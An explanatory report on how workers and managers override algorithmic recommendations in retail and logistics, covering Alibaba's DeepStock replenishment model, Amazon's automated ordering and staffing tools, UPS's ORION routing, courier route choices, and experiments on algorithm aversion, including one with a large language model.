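Xin's figures show how a larger order can backfire. Suppose a warehouse sells 40 bottles a day and has 400 in stock. It normally orders 400 more, which arrive in full after 10 days, just as the old stock runs out. If a worried buyer orders 800 instead, the delivery takes 13 days and contains only 640 bottles. The warehouse is empty for 3 days, loses 120 sales, and then holds 16 days' stock rather than the usual 10. A buyer who notices only the empty shelf may conclude that 800 was too few and order more next time.

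These swings can grow as orders pass from retailers to suppliers to manufacturers. Economists call this the bullwhip effect, and Liu and colleagues report that their algorithms can reduce it.

A company could also leave the decision with the buyer and have its software show the estimated delivery time beside the order. The buyer in the example didn't know that 800 bottles would take 13 days to arrive. The competition compared buyers with final orders, so it doesn't show whether such a warning would have worked as well.

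### Who kept the promoted goods

By November 2021, algorithms replenished more than half of Tmall's products. Xin told Chicago Booth that one buyer used to manage up to thousands of products, many of which rarely sold, and that this number had fallen by 70%. Algorithms alone could not manage products with frequent promotions and price changes, because those orders require coordination with departments such as marketing. People also still dealt with suppliers, who may share information that an algorithm can't capture.

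The forecast trial by Kesavan and colleagues supports a similar division of work, in which people review only the products where they can add the most.

The researchers estimate that, for goods with sales of $10 million a day, the first algorithm could add $19 million a year to Alibaba's profit and the version that models suppliers could add $31 million. Those gains equal about 0.5% and 0.8% of the goods' annual sales of $3.65 billion.

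### Ordering rules inside the model

Alibaba's early reinforcement learning needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, begun in June 2023, to replace these with one model for all products. By October 2025, DeepStock managed replenishment for all of the products that Alibaba itself stocks and sells on Tmall. These number more than 100,000 across about 20 warehouses, or more than one million product-warehouse pairs.

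People could not realistically check each of these orders. Alibaba typically reviews a product's stock every 4 or 7 days. Even if every review were weekly, spending 30 seconds on each order would take over 200 full-time staff. If nobody looks at most orders, the model has to avoid the mistakes that a planner would have caught.

DeepStock's model is a neural network, a program that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs. An ordinary version would choose the order quantity directly and would have to learn from scratch that a full warehouse needs fewer deliveries. DeepStock instead reaches an order in four steps:

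1. The network reads data about the product, such as its lead time, upcoming promotions and stock, and produces five weights.
2. The software multiplies the weights by recent sales, longer-term sales, a near-term forecast, a longer-term forecast and a constant. The sum is a target for total stock.
3. The software subtracts the stock already in the warehouse or on its way.
4. It orders the difference, or nothing if the difference is negative.

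The last two steps are the same order-up-to rule that the electronics manufacturer used for spare parts. In an invented example, a drink sells 280 bottles a week, and all four demand figures are 280. The warehouse orders weekly and waits a week for delivery, so its stock must cover two weeks. If the weights are 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to 2, and the constant adds 40 bottles, the target is 2 × 280 + 40 = 600 bottles.

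| Situation | Target | In stock or on its way | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| Warehouse already full | 600 | 650 | 0 |
| Near-term forecast rises from 280 to 350 | 656 | 450 | 206 |

A poorly trained network without these steps might order 400 bottles for the full warehouse, or order less when the forecast rises. A planner would have to notice and correct either mistake. With the steps built in, from the start of training, existing stock reduces the order and higher demand raises it. The weights also help one model handle products with very different sales volumes, because the same weights produce an order roughly 1,000 times as large for a product that sells 10,000 a week as for one that sells 10.

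The third row of the table assumes that the forecast includes whatever is about to raise demand. If the cause is a festival that isn't in the data, the forecast stays at 280 and the order at 150, even though every step has worked correctly. The rules can replace a planner's common sense but not information that only the planner has.

The rules also don't block bad orders outright. Xie and colleagues point out that the network can in principle learn to undo them. For example, it could raise the target whenever stock is high, because the stock level is one of its inputs. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, therefore slightly overstates the effect when it describes the AI as "forced to respect basic inventory logic". A company that wants a guarantee would still need a hard limit, such as a maximum order.

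The rules made a large difference in simulations on 5,000 product histories from February to April 2025. The table compares three versions of the model with the one that used both rules. Positive numbers mean a version did worse than the one with both rules.

| Version of the model | Share of days ending out of stock | Average time a unit spends in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | +10.10 points | +6.13 days |
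| Subtracts existing stock from a target | +6.03 points | +6.46 days |
| Applies weights to demand figures | +4.41 points | −0.41 days |

Each version had ten training attempts of about a day each. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search might have narrowed the gap between the versions with and without the rules. But ten days was a realistic limit for Alibaba, which aims to retrain the model every month and a half.

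### What the gains at Tmall compare

The results from live use compare DeepStock with earlier algorithms or earlier periods. None compares it with a planner who could change its orders.

| Period | Products | Comparison | Change in share of days out of stock | Change in time in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products | The other 90%, before and after | −0.83 points | −9.53 days |
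| April 2025 | All imported products | Simulation of the previous algorithms | No clear difference | −1 day |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the previous algorithms | No clear difference | −2 days |
| July–August 2025 | Imported products | Same months of 2024 | Not noticeably worse | −20% |

The first result may look far better than the others partly because Alibaba chose products that already had serious stock problems. Such products often improve without any new algorithm. If a failed promotion leaves a warehouse with 60 days' stock of a shampoo, that figure will fall as customers buy it. Comparing the shampoo with products that had no such surplus would make DeepStock appear to have caused the fall.

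The April 2025 results are more convincing because Alibaba simulated what the previous algorithms would have ordered, using that month's actual delivery times and ordering intervals, though this depends on the simulation being accurate. The summer comparison is the weakest because, as Xie and colleagues say, it doesn't rigorously control for other changes between the two years.

DeepStock's gains were largest on popular products. Among domestic goods, it cut the time in stock by 4.04 days for the fastest sellers and by 0.64 days for the slowest. In 2021, Alibaba wanted its buyers to concentrate on the fast sellers. DeepStock was compared with older algorithms, so its gains don't show that algorithms have since beaten buyers on these products. The model now takes upcoming promotions into account, which may weaken the case for leaving promoted goods to buyers. Xie and colleagues don't say whether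 a buyer can still change an order.

DeepStock also seems to lack the feature that helped the earlier algorithm in lockdowns. Its training simulation assumes that every order, whatever its size, arrives in full after a fixed number of days. Xie and colleagues say that, in their experience, training on a simpler model has benefits that outweigh those of a more realistic one. That may be right in normal times, and all the results above come from after the lockdowns. A person who could step in might be useful in another supply crisis, although Alibaba's buyers made matters worse last time.

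Assuming average stock worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that DeepStock reduced stock by 350 million yuan (about $50 million), which frees up that cash once. It estimates that not having to finance that stock saves another 13.3 million yuan (about $1.8 million) a year, excluding any saving in buyers' wages.

### How Amazon discouraged overrides

Amazon's vendor managers traditionally decided how much of a brand's goods to buy and which warehouses to put them in, and negotiated the price. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how the company automated this work. In 2012, senior leaders began to examine whether people needed to do these tasks. A machine-learning team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with Amazon's actual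 figures. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million to cover, and the methods failed for products that sold only occasionally.

Once the predictions were good enough, vendor managers saw them as recommendations. In 2015, the project became "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers soon set high targets for the share of actions the software should complete without a person.

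Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* describes how Amazon tightened its rules on overrides. At first, managers could easily change a decision, for example by increasing an order when a brand told Amazon about an upcoming advertising campaign. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and the company increasingly discouraged changes. According to TheWrap, some changes needed approval from a category manager, a very senior executive.

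Requiring a reason may filter out casual overrides, but a target for hands-off decisions rewards managers for following the algorithm whether or not the result is good. A vendor manager who has heard about an advertising campaign may let an order that is too small go through because correcting it would require an explanation and count against the target.

Bloomberg reports that Amazon's suppliers began entering their offers for short sales called "lightning deals" in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how much it would buy. The software could then directly receive some of the information that suppliers once gave vendor managers by phone.

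Amazon says it automated tasks under the programme so that it could reassign people to build new products. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the company was merging its retail team with the team that ran its marketplace for outside sellers. Several executives had left or changed jobs, and the company had made a rare round of layoffs. Some former employees were working or consulting for brands that wanted to stand out on Amazon's site. None of these sources includes the number of people who moved to each kind of work.

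They also don't give any figures for how stockouts, stock levels or profit changed when overrides became harder. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, told Bloomberg that "the numbers don't lie" and that the automated model was better, but the article doesn't include those numbers. Bloomberg reports an operating margin of 10% for the marketplace and 5% for the retail business, but this difference can't be used to judge overrides because Amazon doesn't have to buy the stock that marketplace sellers offer. Hands off the Wheel is good evidence that a very large retailer can run this way, but it doesn't show how much the managers' changes had been worth.

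### Letting the software make its own mistakes

Amazon also automated decisions about how many workers each part of a warehouse needs. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 on AutoFlow, a program used at a warehouse near Seattle. Engineers built it by studying managers' spreadsheets, and early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

In spring 2019, executives told the warehouse's managers to rely on AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could still override it if they saw something go wrong, but they were mostly told to hold back. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, said the message was to "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He believed his team would have done better than the software. At first, AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, moving workers to new stations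 and then back a couple of hours later.

This approach deliberately accepts worse results for a while. If managers correct every bad recommendation before anyone carries it out, engineers never see the damage it would have caused and may not know what to fix. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that AutoFlow did improve, but gives no figures for the improvement or for the cost of the earlier mistakes. Amazon later moved troubleshooting from individual warehouses to an office in Arizona, a human-on-the-loop design in which one employee could monitor several sites.

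### Managers who worked around the staffing software

In July 2026, Business Insider reported from internal documents and messages that Amazon warehouse managers were ignoring a newer set of staffing tools. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an account of that report by the Chinese news site IT之家, one tool drafts staffing plans, another recommends moving workers between areas, and a third records where support staff are working. Amazon planned to extend the tools to dozens of sites in North America and expected them to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* describes a related system that plans labour across more than 100 North American sorting centres, with fully autonomous planning as the goal.

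HuffPost Spain's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that some of the managers complained that the software removed workers after a brief dip in parcels, even though the volume could recover within minutes. One pointed out that it treated a large, strong man and a small woman of 67 as equally good at chasing parcels. These are examples of private information, since the manager can see who is on shift and the software apparently has no data on workers' strength.

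Managers also had reasons to override good recommendations. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* says that they resisted most when they thought the software would leave their own area short of staff. For example, if moving five people from packing to loading got 500 more parcels out of loading and 300 fewer out of packing, the warehouse might benefit, but the packing manager's figures would fall, so that manager would have good reason to refuse. According to IT之家, internal documents also described managers who overstaffed their areas and edited time records to hide hours.

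Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations alone were not enough, and one document set enforcement as the goal for 2026. According to another, Amazon couldn't measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Enforcing a random selection of decisions would be enough to measure accuracy, as in the car-parts trials. If Amazon enforced every decision, it could no longer tell when managers would have done better.

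Saying that Amazon has made the tools mandatory would go too far. The company told Business Insider that the report's central premise was incorrect. It said it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. It also called the savings theoretical.

Amazon gave managers back some control during the pilot. Newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account of the same report, describes a manager who, soon after enforcement began, asked for it to stop and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to switch it off "for now". This was a very small reversal, and the account gives no figures on whether the warehouse ran better afterwards. Lasting reversals may be more common than published cases suggest, because companies have little reason to announce that they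 have abandoned an automated system and gone back to consulting staff.

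## Drivers and packers who depart from the plan

Alibaba made its algorithm's orders final, but the workers who pack the boxes and drive the vans can still depart from the plan without asking anyone. They may do so because they have information the planning software lacks, such as that a carton is dented or a road is closed, or because the instruction is too awkward to follow.

### Two reasons to take a bigger box

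*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at Alibaba's warehouses. Software specified which box each packer should use, which items to put in it and in what order, to minimize empty space. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by using a larger box.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. Packers make information deviations when they have a better solution because they have information the algorithm lacks. They make complexity deviations when they can't or don't want to follow the instruction exactly.

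Suppose the software lists a lamp as 30 cm tall and recommends a 32 cm box, but the lamp's protective sleeve makes it 34 cm. A packer who takes a larger box has made an information deviation, and the company can prevent the next one by correcting the measurement. Now suppose twelve small items fit into the recommended box in only one arrangement. A packer who gives up after 20 seconds and takes a larger box has made a complexity deviation. The measurements were right, so the company needs to give an easier instruction. The warehouse's records could show both cases as a switch from box 3 to box 4.

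A complexity deviation can still save the company money. At $18 an hour, 20 seconds of packing costs 10 cents. If the larger box costs 5 cents more but saves those 20 seconds, a packer who takes it immediately saves the company 5 cents. A packer who tries the small box first and then switches wastes the 20 seconds and still uses the larger box.

### Changing the instruction before the packer does

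The researchers designed an algorithm to prevent these wasted attempts. It uses machine learning to predict which packages packers are likely to move to a larger box, and changes the instructions for those "targeted packages" beforehand. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) gives orders with many items or unusual shapes as examples of orders that are hard to pack as instructed.

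Alibaba tested the algorithm by randomly assigning orders to the new version or the original. The trial ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues' (2022) summary of the paper for Northwestern University's Kellogg School.

Among targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box than the algorithm recommended fell from 29.5% with the original algorithm to 23.8% with the new one. (The Kellogg summary gives 30.1% and 24.5%, a similar drop.) Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. The original rate of 29.5% is about five times the overall deviation rate, so the software was fairly good at identifying orders where packers were likely to deviate.

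The time saved is surprisingly large for a modest fall in switching. For every 1,000 targeted packages, packers made 57 fewer switches and saved the time it takes to pack 45 average packages. If the whole saving came from avoided switches, each one saved 79% of the time it takes to pack an average package. That is possible if switching means unpacking everything and starting again. More likely, the larger box also helped packers who would otherwise have struggled to fit everything into the small one without switching. A company that only counted overrides would miss those packers, because they followed the software's instructions.

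The new algorithm also wastes some cardboard, because it sometimes recommends a larger box for an order that a packer would have fitted into the smaller one. Miller says that the cost of boxes may rise but that the time saved is worth more, and reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

Packers in both groups could choose another box, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened if Alibaba had forced them to follow the original instructions, which they couldn't have done for the lamp.

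### How UPS made its routes usable

UPS, the American parcel company, also had to change its software to suit the people who would use it. Its routing system, ORION, gives each of 55,000 US drivers a sequence for the day's stops, which typically number 140 to 160. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by five UPS employees, describes how the company developed the system.

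Before ORION, engineers drew up a "base route" for each area, which stayed in use for two years or more. Drivers roughly followed it, and UPS taught them to use their judgement to adjust it. The first version of ORION did not use the base route and looked for the cheapest sequence that met the promised delivery times. A team drove the resulting routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them.

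The routes had no consistent pattern from day to day and did not account for how workers had loaded the van, so drivers needed longer to find each parcel. The routes put some business deliveries near the end of the day, when customers expected the driver to collect parcels, not deliver them. The maps also showed some customers in the wrong place. A driver who ignored such a route would often have been making an information deviation.

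UPS gave the team 12 months to prove the idea could work. The team spent months building routes by hand for a single delivery area, and decided to put the base route back into the calculation. The software uses past deliveries to work out each customer's usual range of positions on the route, such as 3rd to 10th. It places a customer outside that range only if the new route saves enough to cover a penalty for each position outside. Planners can change the range, which is useful before Christmas, when vans are so full that drivers may need to stay close to the base route.

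The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both increase the risk of accidents. UPS corrected the maps using GPS traces from the vans and the locations that drivers' handheld computers record at each delivery. Drivers had been working around the errors from memory, and the company could now fix them for everyone.

Despite these changes, the sequence still often looks wrong to a driver. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a demonstration in which ORION sent the driver past several homes that were due deliveries, because returning later was cheaper. UPS therefore has every driver take two simulated ORION rides in their own van before requiring them to follow ORION's routes. Staff who don't understand a route can press a key to send it to the company's specialists.

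In practice, UPS probably does not strictly require drivers to follow the sequence planned by ORION, its routing software. In 2016, UPS told Transport Topics that it encouraged drivers to use their own judgement if they saw a way to improve on the sequence. For instance, a driver running ahead of schedule might make an extra stop nearby. ORION did not update a route after the van left in the morning, so only the driver could respond to later changes. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers can do better than ORION, partly because of gaps in its data.

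### What the savings at UPS include

ORION cost UPS more than $295 million to develop and deploy. By December 2015, it had saved a total of $320 million, and the company expected savings of $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it. A UPS finance group with no stake in the project estimated and verified the benefits.

The expected savings are at least consistent with each other. UPS predicted that its drivers would drive 100 million fewer miles a year. For 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year, that is about 7.3 miles per driver per day. Jack Levis, the UPS executive in charge of the project, told Transport Topics that one mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year, which puts the total savings at about $364 million a year.

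These company figures don't isolate the effect of drivers' discretion. UPS compares operations with ORION to operations without it, and drivers could use their judgement in both cases. Some of the gains also came from planners, who divided parcels between vans more evenly by using ORION's estimates of how long each route would take.

Holland and colleagues report that ORION's adjustments to the base route are better on average than drivers' own. In one example, ORION's route was 30 miles shorter because the driver had visited two neighbourhoods twice. That supports giving drivers a computed route to start from. Levis told Transport Topics that technology and a person together do better than either alone, but UPS has published no comparison with drivers who had to follow every ORION route exactly. Such a comparison could show whether drivers' remaining changes increase or reduce the $300 million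 to $400 million.

### Teaching software to route like a driver

UPS worked out by hand what made a route usable, whereas Amazon asked outside researchers to write software that could learn this from drivers' behaviour. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, named after the final leg of a delivery to the customer's door. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model.

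Amazon's drivers often departed from its planned routes, so the company gave the teams thousands of sequences that experienced drivers had actually followed and asked them to predict how such drivers would order new sets of stops. A model scored well if its sequence matched the driver's, whether or not the driver's route was the quickest.

Much of what drivers do depends on zones, the small areas into which Amazon groups its stops. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) describes an entry that first ordered the zones and then the stops within each one. The team also reversed some routes so that stops with more packages came earlier. The team tried machine-learning models that predicted the sequence directly, but with only about 6,000 routes to learn from, they did no better than its simpler benchmarks.

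Researchers have kept using the data since the challenge ended. Several have applied inverse optimisation, which works backwards from a decision to the goals that would explain it. If drivers regularly spend 4 extra minutes to finish one zone before starting the next, researchers can infer that drivers consider leaving a zone unfinished at least as bad as a 4-minute delay. The software can then include a matching penalty in its calculations and produce routes that drivers are more likely to follow.

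*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) applied a method of this kind to 6,112 of the challenge's routes and tested it on another 3,072. The method used only travel times and zones, and produced rules that a person can read. With these rules, the model predicted drivers' routes better than models that learned only a travel cost between each pair of stops. Because the rules are readable, a manager can ask drivers why they follow one and remove it if there is no good reason.

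That check is important because drivers may have bad reasons as well as good ones. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) treats expert drivers' routes as a source of knowledge about real conditions. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) notes more cautiously that the order in which a driver visits zones may reflect knowledge of local conditions or merely a preference. If every driver avoids one street where a school lets out at three o'clock and another where roadworks finished last month, a model trained on their routes would learn to avoid both.

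*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the challenge for leaving out the total cost of a route, one of delivery companies' main concerns. It proposes balancing that cost against drivers' preferences. A company could then see, for example, that a route much closer to its drivers' habits costs 2% more, and decide whether to pay the difference.

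### Couriers who go to the nearest stop

In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) examined how good drivers' routes are, using six months of data from couriers in Shanghai who worked for Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. They trained a model to predict how long each trip between stops would take, then computed the quickest order for 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops.

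In 47% of cases, couriers went to the stop that the calculation favoured. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul call this adherence, but they don't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so many couriers may never have seen a recommendation. They cite an earlier study by Li and Phillips in which 75% of deliveries did not follow the prescribed order.

The couriers strongly preferred nearby stops. If the best next stop was more than about 37% further away than another, in both distance and time, they were more likely to choose the other one. They also departed from the computed route more when the problem was harder. With two packages left, they made the computed choice 65% of the time (choosing at random would give 50%), and with 14 or more left, less than 30% of the time. They seem to have departed from the route more because the problem was complex than because they had information the algorithm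 lacked, since a person can easily compare two routes but not the billions of possible orders for 14 stops.

The next table shows how much longer the couriers' routes were than the computed ones, using the model's predicted times for both.

| Routes | Median extra time | Average extra time | At least as quick as the computed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 91% | 6.2% |
| Courier with more than 11 days' experience | 54% | 83% | 6.2% |
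| Courier with 11 days or fewer | 55% | 125% | 6.5% |
| Up to 9 stops | 29% | 86% | 11.5% |
| More than 9 stops | 80% | 97% | 0.2% |

Experience made almost no difference to a typical route but helped couriers avoid very slow ones. For new couriers, the worst 1% of routes took at least 8.6 times as long as the computed route, compared with at least 4.4 times for experienced couriers. An "experienced" courier here may have worked for only 12 days, so the table doesn't measure the effect of ten years' experience.

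The 54% overstates how much time a company could save by making couriers follow the computed route. That route is by definition the one with the lowest predicted time, so any other order looks slower, even if the courier knows a real shortcut. A courier's route could match or beat it only if the courier followed the same order or the predictions changed during the day.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul partly address this by comparing predicted times with actual ones. If couriers chose slow-looking routes to avoid traffic, those routes should have taken less time than predicted. The median route took 51% longer than predicted, and the routes that looked slowest did no better against their predictions than the rest. This is fairly good evidence that most couriers weren't using better knowledge of the traffic.

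However, the data contain nothing about the customers. A courier may drive 10 minutes out of the way at noon because an office will be closed later, which saves a second trip the next day, but the calculation counts only the 10 minutes lost. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul note that around 10–15% of packages need another delivery attempt, so this kind of knowledge could be very useful. Only a trial that sent some couriers on the computed routes would show whether it makes up for the extra driving.

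They suggest showing couriers only two or three possible next stops, which would prevent the worst choices and leave some freedom. Nobody has tested this in their setting. It should reduce complexity deviations, but it could also block information deviations, because the courier who knows about the office couldn't choose it if it wasn't on the list.

Drivers' own interests can also explain a deviation. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite research by Arora and colleagues on drivers who recorded a delivery as failed without attempting it. Some of their reasons might be sensible grounds for waiting, such as earlier failed attempts at the address and a good chance of success the next day. Another reason was that the customer was unlikely to complain.

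### A cruise control that drivers couldn't switch off

A company might try to prevent deviations by giving drivers a system they can't turn off. Loske and Klumpp (2021), in *Intelligent and efficient?*, compared three groups of professional truck drivers, 90 in total, who supplied shops. One group had no assistance system, another had a system they couldn't turn off, and the third had one they could. The system included cruise control, but it did not plan the route or drive the truck by itself.

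The group that could turn the system off was the most efficient. Drivers who couldn't turn it off used it more, but they deliberately overrode the cruise control by flooring the accelerator or braking, which raised diesel consumption and costs.

Loske and Klumpp measured efficiency with data envelopment analysis, which scores each driver against the best performers in the sample. In the simplest case, if two drivers deliver the same load over the same distance and one uses 100 litres of diesel while the other uses 110, the first scores 100% and the second 91%. With several inputs and outputs, the method weights them separately for each driver to make that driver's score as high as possible. The scores depend on which inputs and outputs the researchers include, a limitation Loske and Klumpp acknowledge. If they left out punctuality, for example, a driver who saved fuel by arriving late would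 look efficient.

The study compared three groups, and its abstract doesn't mention random assignment, so the most efficient group may have had easier routes or better drivers. Even so, the pedal use gives a direct reason why the drivers without a switch used more fuel.

Loske and Klumpp call the group without a switch "AI-alone", which is misleading because a person drove every truck. In a press release from the University of Göttingen, they conclude that trucking will still need human experience and decision-making in the longer term. That may well be true, but their study can't show it because it included no driverless trucks.

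Loske and Klumpp got a different result in a separate study of route planning for German shops, finding efficiency advantages at two depots that made full use of AI-based routing. Two depots are too few to generalise from, and planners who accept a route don't face the hills and traffic that lead truck drivers to use the pedals.

### Letting order pickers choose their next task

Order picking, in which warehouse workers collect the items for each customer's order from the shelves, accounts for 55% of a warehouse's operating costs, according to INFORMS. De Lombaert and colleagues ran a field experiment comparing pickers who could choose their next task with pickers whose tasks the system assigned. INFORMS reports that choice can improve job satisfaction and motivation without reducing productivity.

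The pickers chose between tasks, which is a milder form of control than rejecting an instruction. If two orders have to leave the warehouse by noon, it may matter little which one a picker collects first, but a delivery driver who swaps two stops can make every later customer wait longer. A company that wants to give workers more control could therefore start by letting them choose the order of tasks where it hardly matters, and fix the sequence only for urgent orders.

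Giving workers a choice may benefit the company even if productivity stays the same. Suppose a warehouse has 200 pickers and spends $3,000 to replace each one who leaves. If having a choice persuades ten more of them to stay each year, the company saves $30,000, which would not show up in a comparison of items picked per hour.

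## Laboratory and classroom experiments on changing recommendations

Order pickers may value having a choice even if it doesn't change how much they pick. People who use forecasts seem to value it too, because in laboratory experiments they were more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its answers a little. Experiments also let researchers compare how people and software handle the same problem, separately and together, which companies rarely do. The researchers know exactly what every decision earned.

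### People use an algorithm more if they can change it slightly

People often stop using an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal version 2018) reports three studies that tested a way to reduce this reluctance. Participants had an incentive to forecast accurately, and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. Some could modify the algorithm's forecasts if they chose to use them.

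*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants were considerably more likely to choose an algorithm if they could modify it, and that they performed better as a result. The amount of freedom made little difference, even when the size of the changes was severely limited. People seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot of it. In the third study, participants who could modify the algorithm were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

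A tight limit on changes to a forecast also limits how much they can increase its error. Suppose an algorithm misses demand by 10 bottles on average and a planner working alone misses by 16. If the planner may move each forecast by at most 2 bottles, the average miss can't exceed 12. If this limited control persuades the planner to use the algorithm instead of working alone, the average miss falls by at least 4 bottles. But like any cap on overrides, the limit also restricts well-informed changes.

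Participants in these experiments could refuse to use the algorithm. Their forecasts presumably improved because they gave up their own weaker ones, so the improvement isn't evidence that their changes to the algorithm's forecasts helped. Under full automation, nobody has to agree to use the algorithm, so allowing small changes is worthwhile only if the changes are good. Acceptance can still matter when a company makes its software compulsory, as it did with the truck drivers who used the pedals to override their cruise control.

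In a later paper with the same main title as the original, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng repeated the experiment with online participants. The results only partly confirmed the original finding and raised problems of reproducibility. Cheng also tested giving people control over how the software is built. Letting them choose the training algorithm (the method by which the software learns from data) reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them change the factors the software learned from did not. People who controlled both the building of the software and its final forecasts were no less averse than people who controlled only one of them.

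Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) challenge the idea that people generally distrust algorithms, arguing in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They point out that many people rely on services such as Google Search and Netflix. They also note that companies selling algorithmic advice often work hard to present it as human, which suggests that the companies expect some distrust. This preference may be compatible with the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues studied, which appears after people learn that an algorithm is imperfect. Planners who compare forecasts with sales every week learn this quickly.

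### Stronger reactions to an AI's mistakes

Planners may also treat software's errors differently when they think it uses AI. Walton College describes research by McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), who ran two laboratory experiments and studied a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Managers lowered forecasts when the software's earlier ones had been too high and raised them when they had been too low. They reacted more strongly when they thought the errors came from an AI system, even if it performed as well as a traditional one. The researchers suggest that people expect more from AI, so they are more disappointed when it fails.

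At the retailer, the label and the software changed at the same time, so the roughly 575,000 observations from its records can't separate the effect of the word "AI" from that of a new model. Laboratory experiments are better suited to this because researchers can put different labels on equally good forecasts. Walton College doesn't give the size of the effect in either setting.

Whether a stronger reaction does harm depends on the cause of the forecast errors. Suppose the errors are purely random, with a variance of 100, and a planner shifts each new forecast by 30% of the last error. The variance rises to 109. If the label "AI" makes the planner shift by 60% instead, the variance rises to 136, so doubling the reaction quadruples the added variance. But if the software's forecasts are too low every week, a stronger reaction removes more of the bias.

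Planners also made smaller changes as the algorithm improved, which suggests that early mistrust of new software can fade. Brau warns that until it does, large corrections could make stock levels less stable, which raises costs and leaves more shelves empty.

### An inventory game with three forms of control

Baek and colleagues tested overrides of order quantities in a classroom game with 69 participants. Each participant managed up to three products, with demand taken from the sales of the fashion retailer H&M. Swimwear arrived as soon as the participant ordered it, and blazers arrived one period later. Orders for trousers had a 75% chance of arriving one period later and a 25% chance of never arriving.

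A classical algorithm recommended each order. It used an order-up-to rule, as the electronics manufacturer and Alibaba did, with a target based on the average of all past demand. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, could then override the recommendation. The model also read the product description and the calendar, which the classical algorithm did not use.

Participants had a different form of control for each product, in random order:

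- They saw the classical recommendation and decided every order.
- They saw both the classical recommendation and the language model's, with its written reasons, and decided every order.
- The language model decided every order, and participants could send it written guidance every four periods.

The score is the shop's profit divided by the profit it would make if it served every customer and had no stock left over. If customers want 1,000 bottles and the shop earns $4 on each, the ideal profit is $4,000, so a profit of $2,000 scores 0.5.

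| Who decides the order | Role of the person | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | None | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the classical recommendation | Decides every order | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the classical recommendation | None | 0.482 |
| Language model that sees the classical recommendation | Gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who sees both recommendations | Decides every order | 0.534 |

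Giving a person the final say raised the score by 24% over the classical algorithm alone and by 11% over the language model alone. Both gains are statistically significant, and the hypotheses were preregistered. Unlike the field trials on profit, the game also included a human-on-the-loop design, which did clearly worse than letting people decide each order. The guided model scored slightly lower than the model without guidance, though chance could explain the difference.

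Guidance may have failed because it was vague and late. One participant told the model to "make more generous orders", which left the model to decide how much more to order. A participant who noticed a problem just after one pause had to wait until the next to give guidance. In interactive optimisation, a person also steers a solver while the software works out the details, but a dispatcher who pins a stop gives the solver a much more exact instruction. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model, more frequent guidance or a better way to turn guidance into quantities could narrow the gap or reverse it.

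### The errors that people caught

The clearest case involved trouser orders that never arrived. The classical algorithm still counted them as stock on its way, so it ordered too little. This error can be large. In a computer-only test with another H&M product, the classical algorithm counted 936 units as on their way and recommended ordering none. The language model inferred that several shipments were lost and only 390 units were still coming, and ordered 210.

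In the classroom, the language model didn't always detect the losses and sometimes followed the classical recommendation. Participants then ordered considerably more in the later periods than the model recommended. In summer, they ordered fewer blazers than it recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. For all three products, they often made large changes just after demand jumped.

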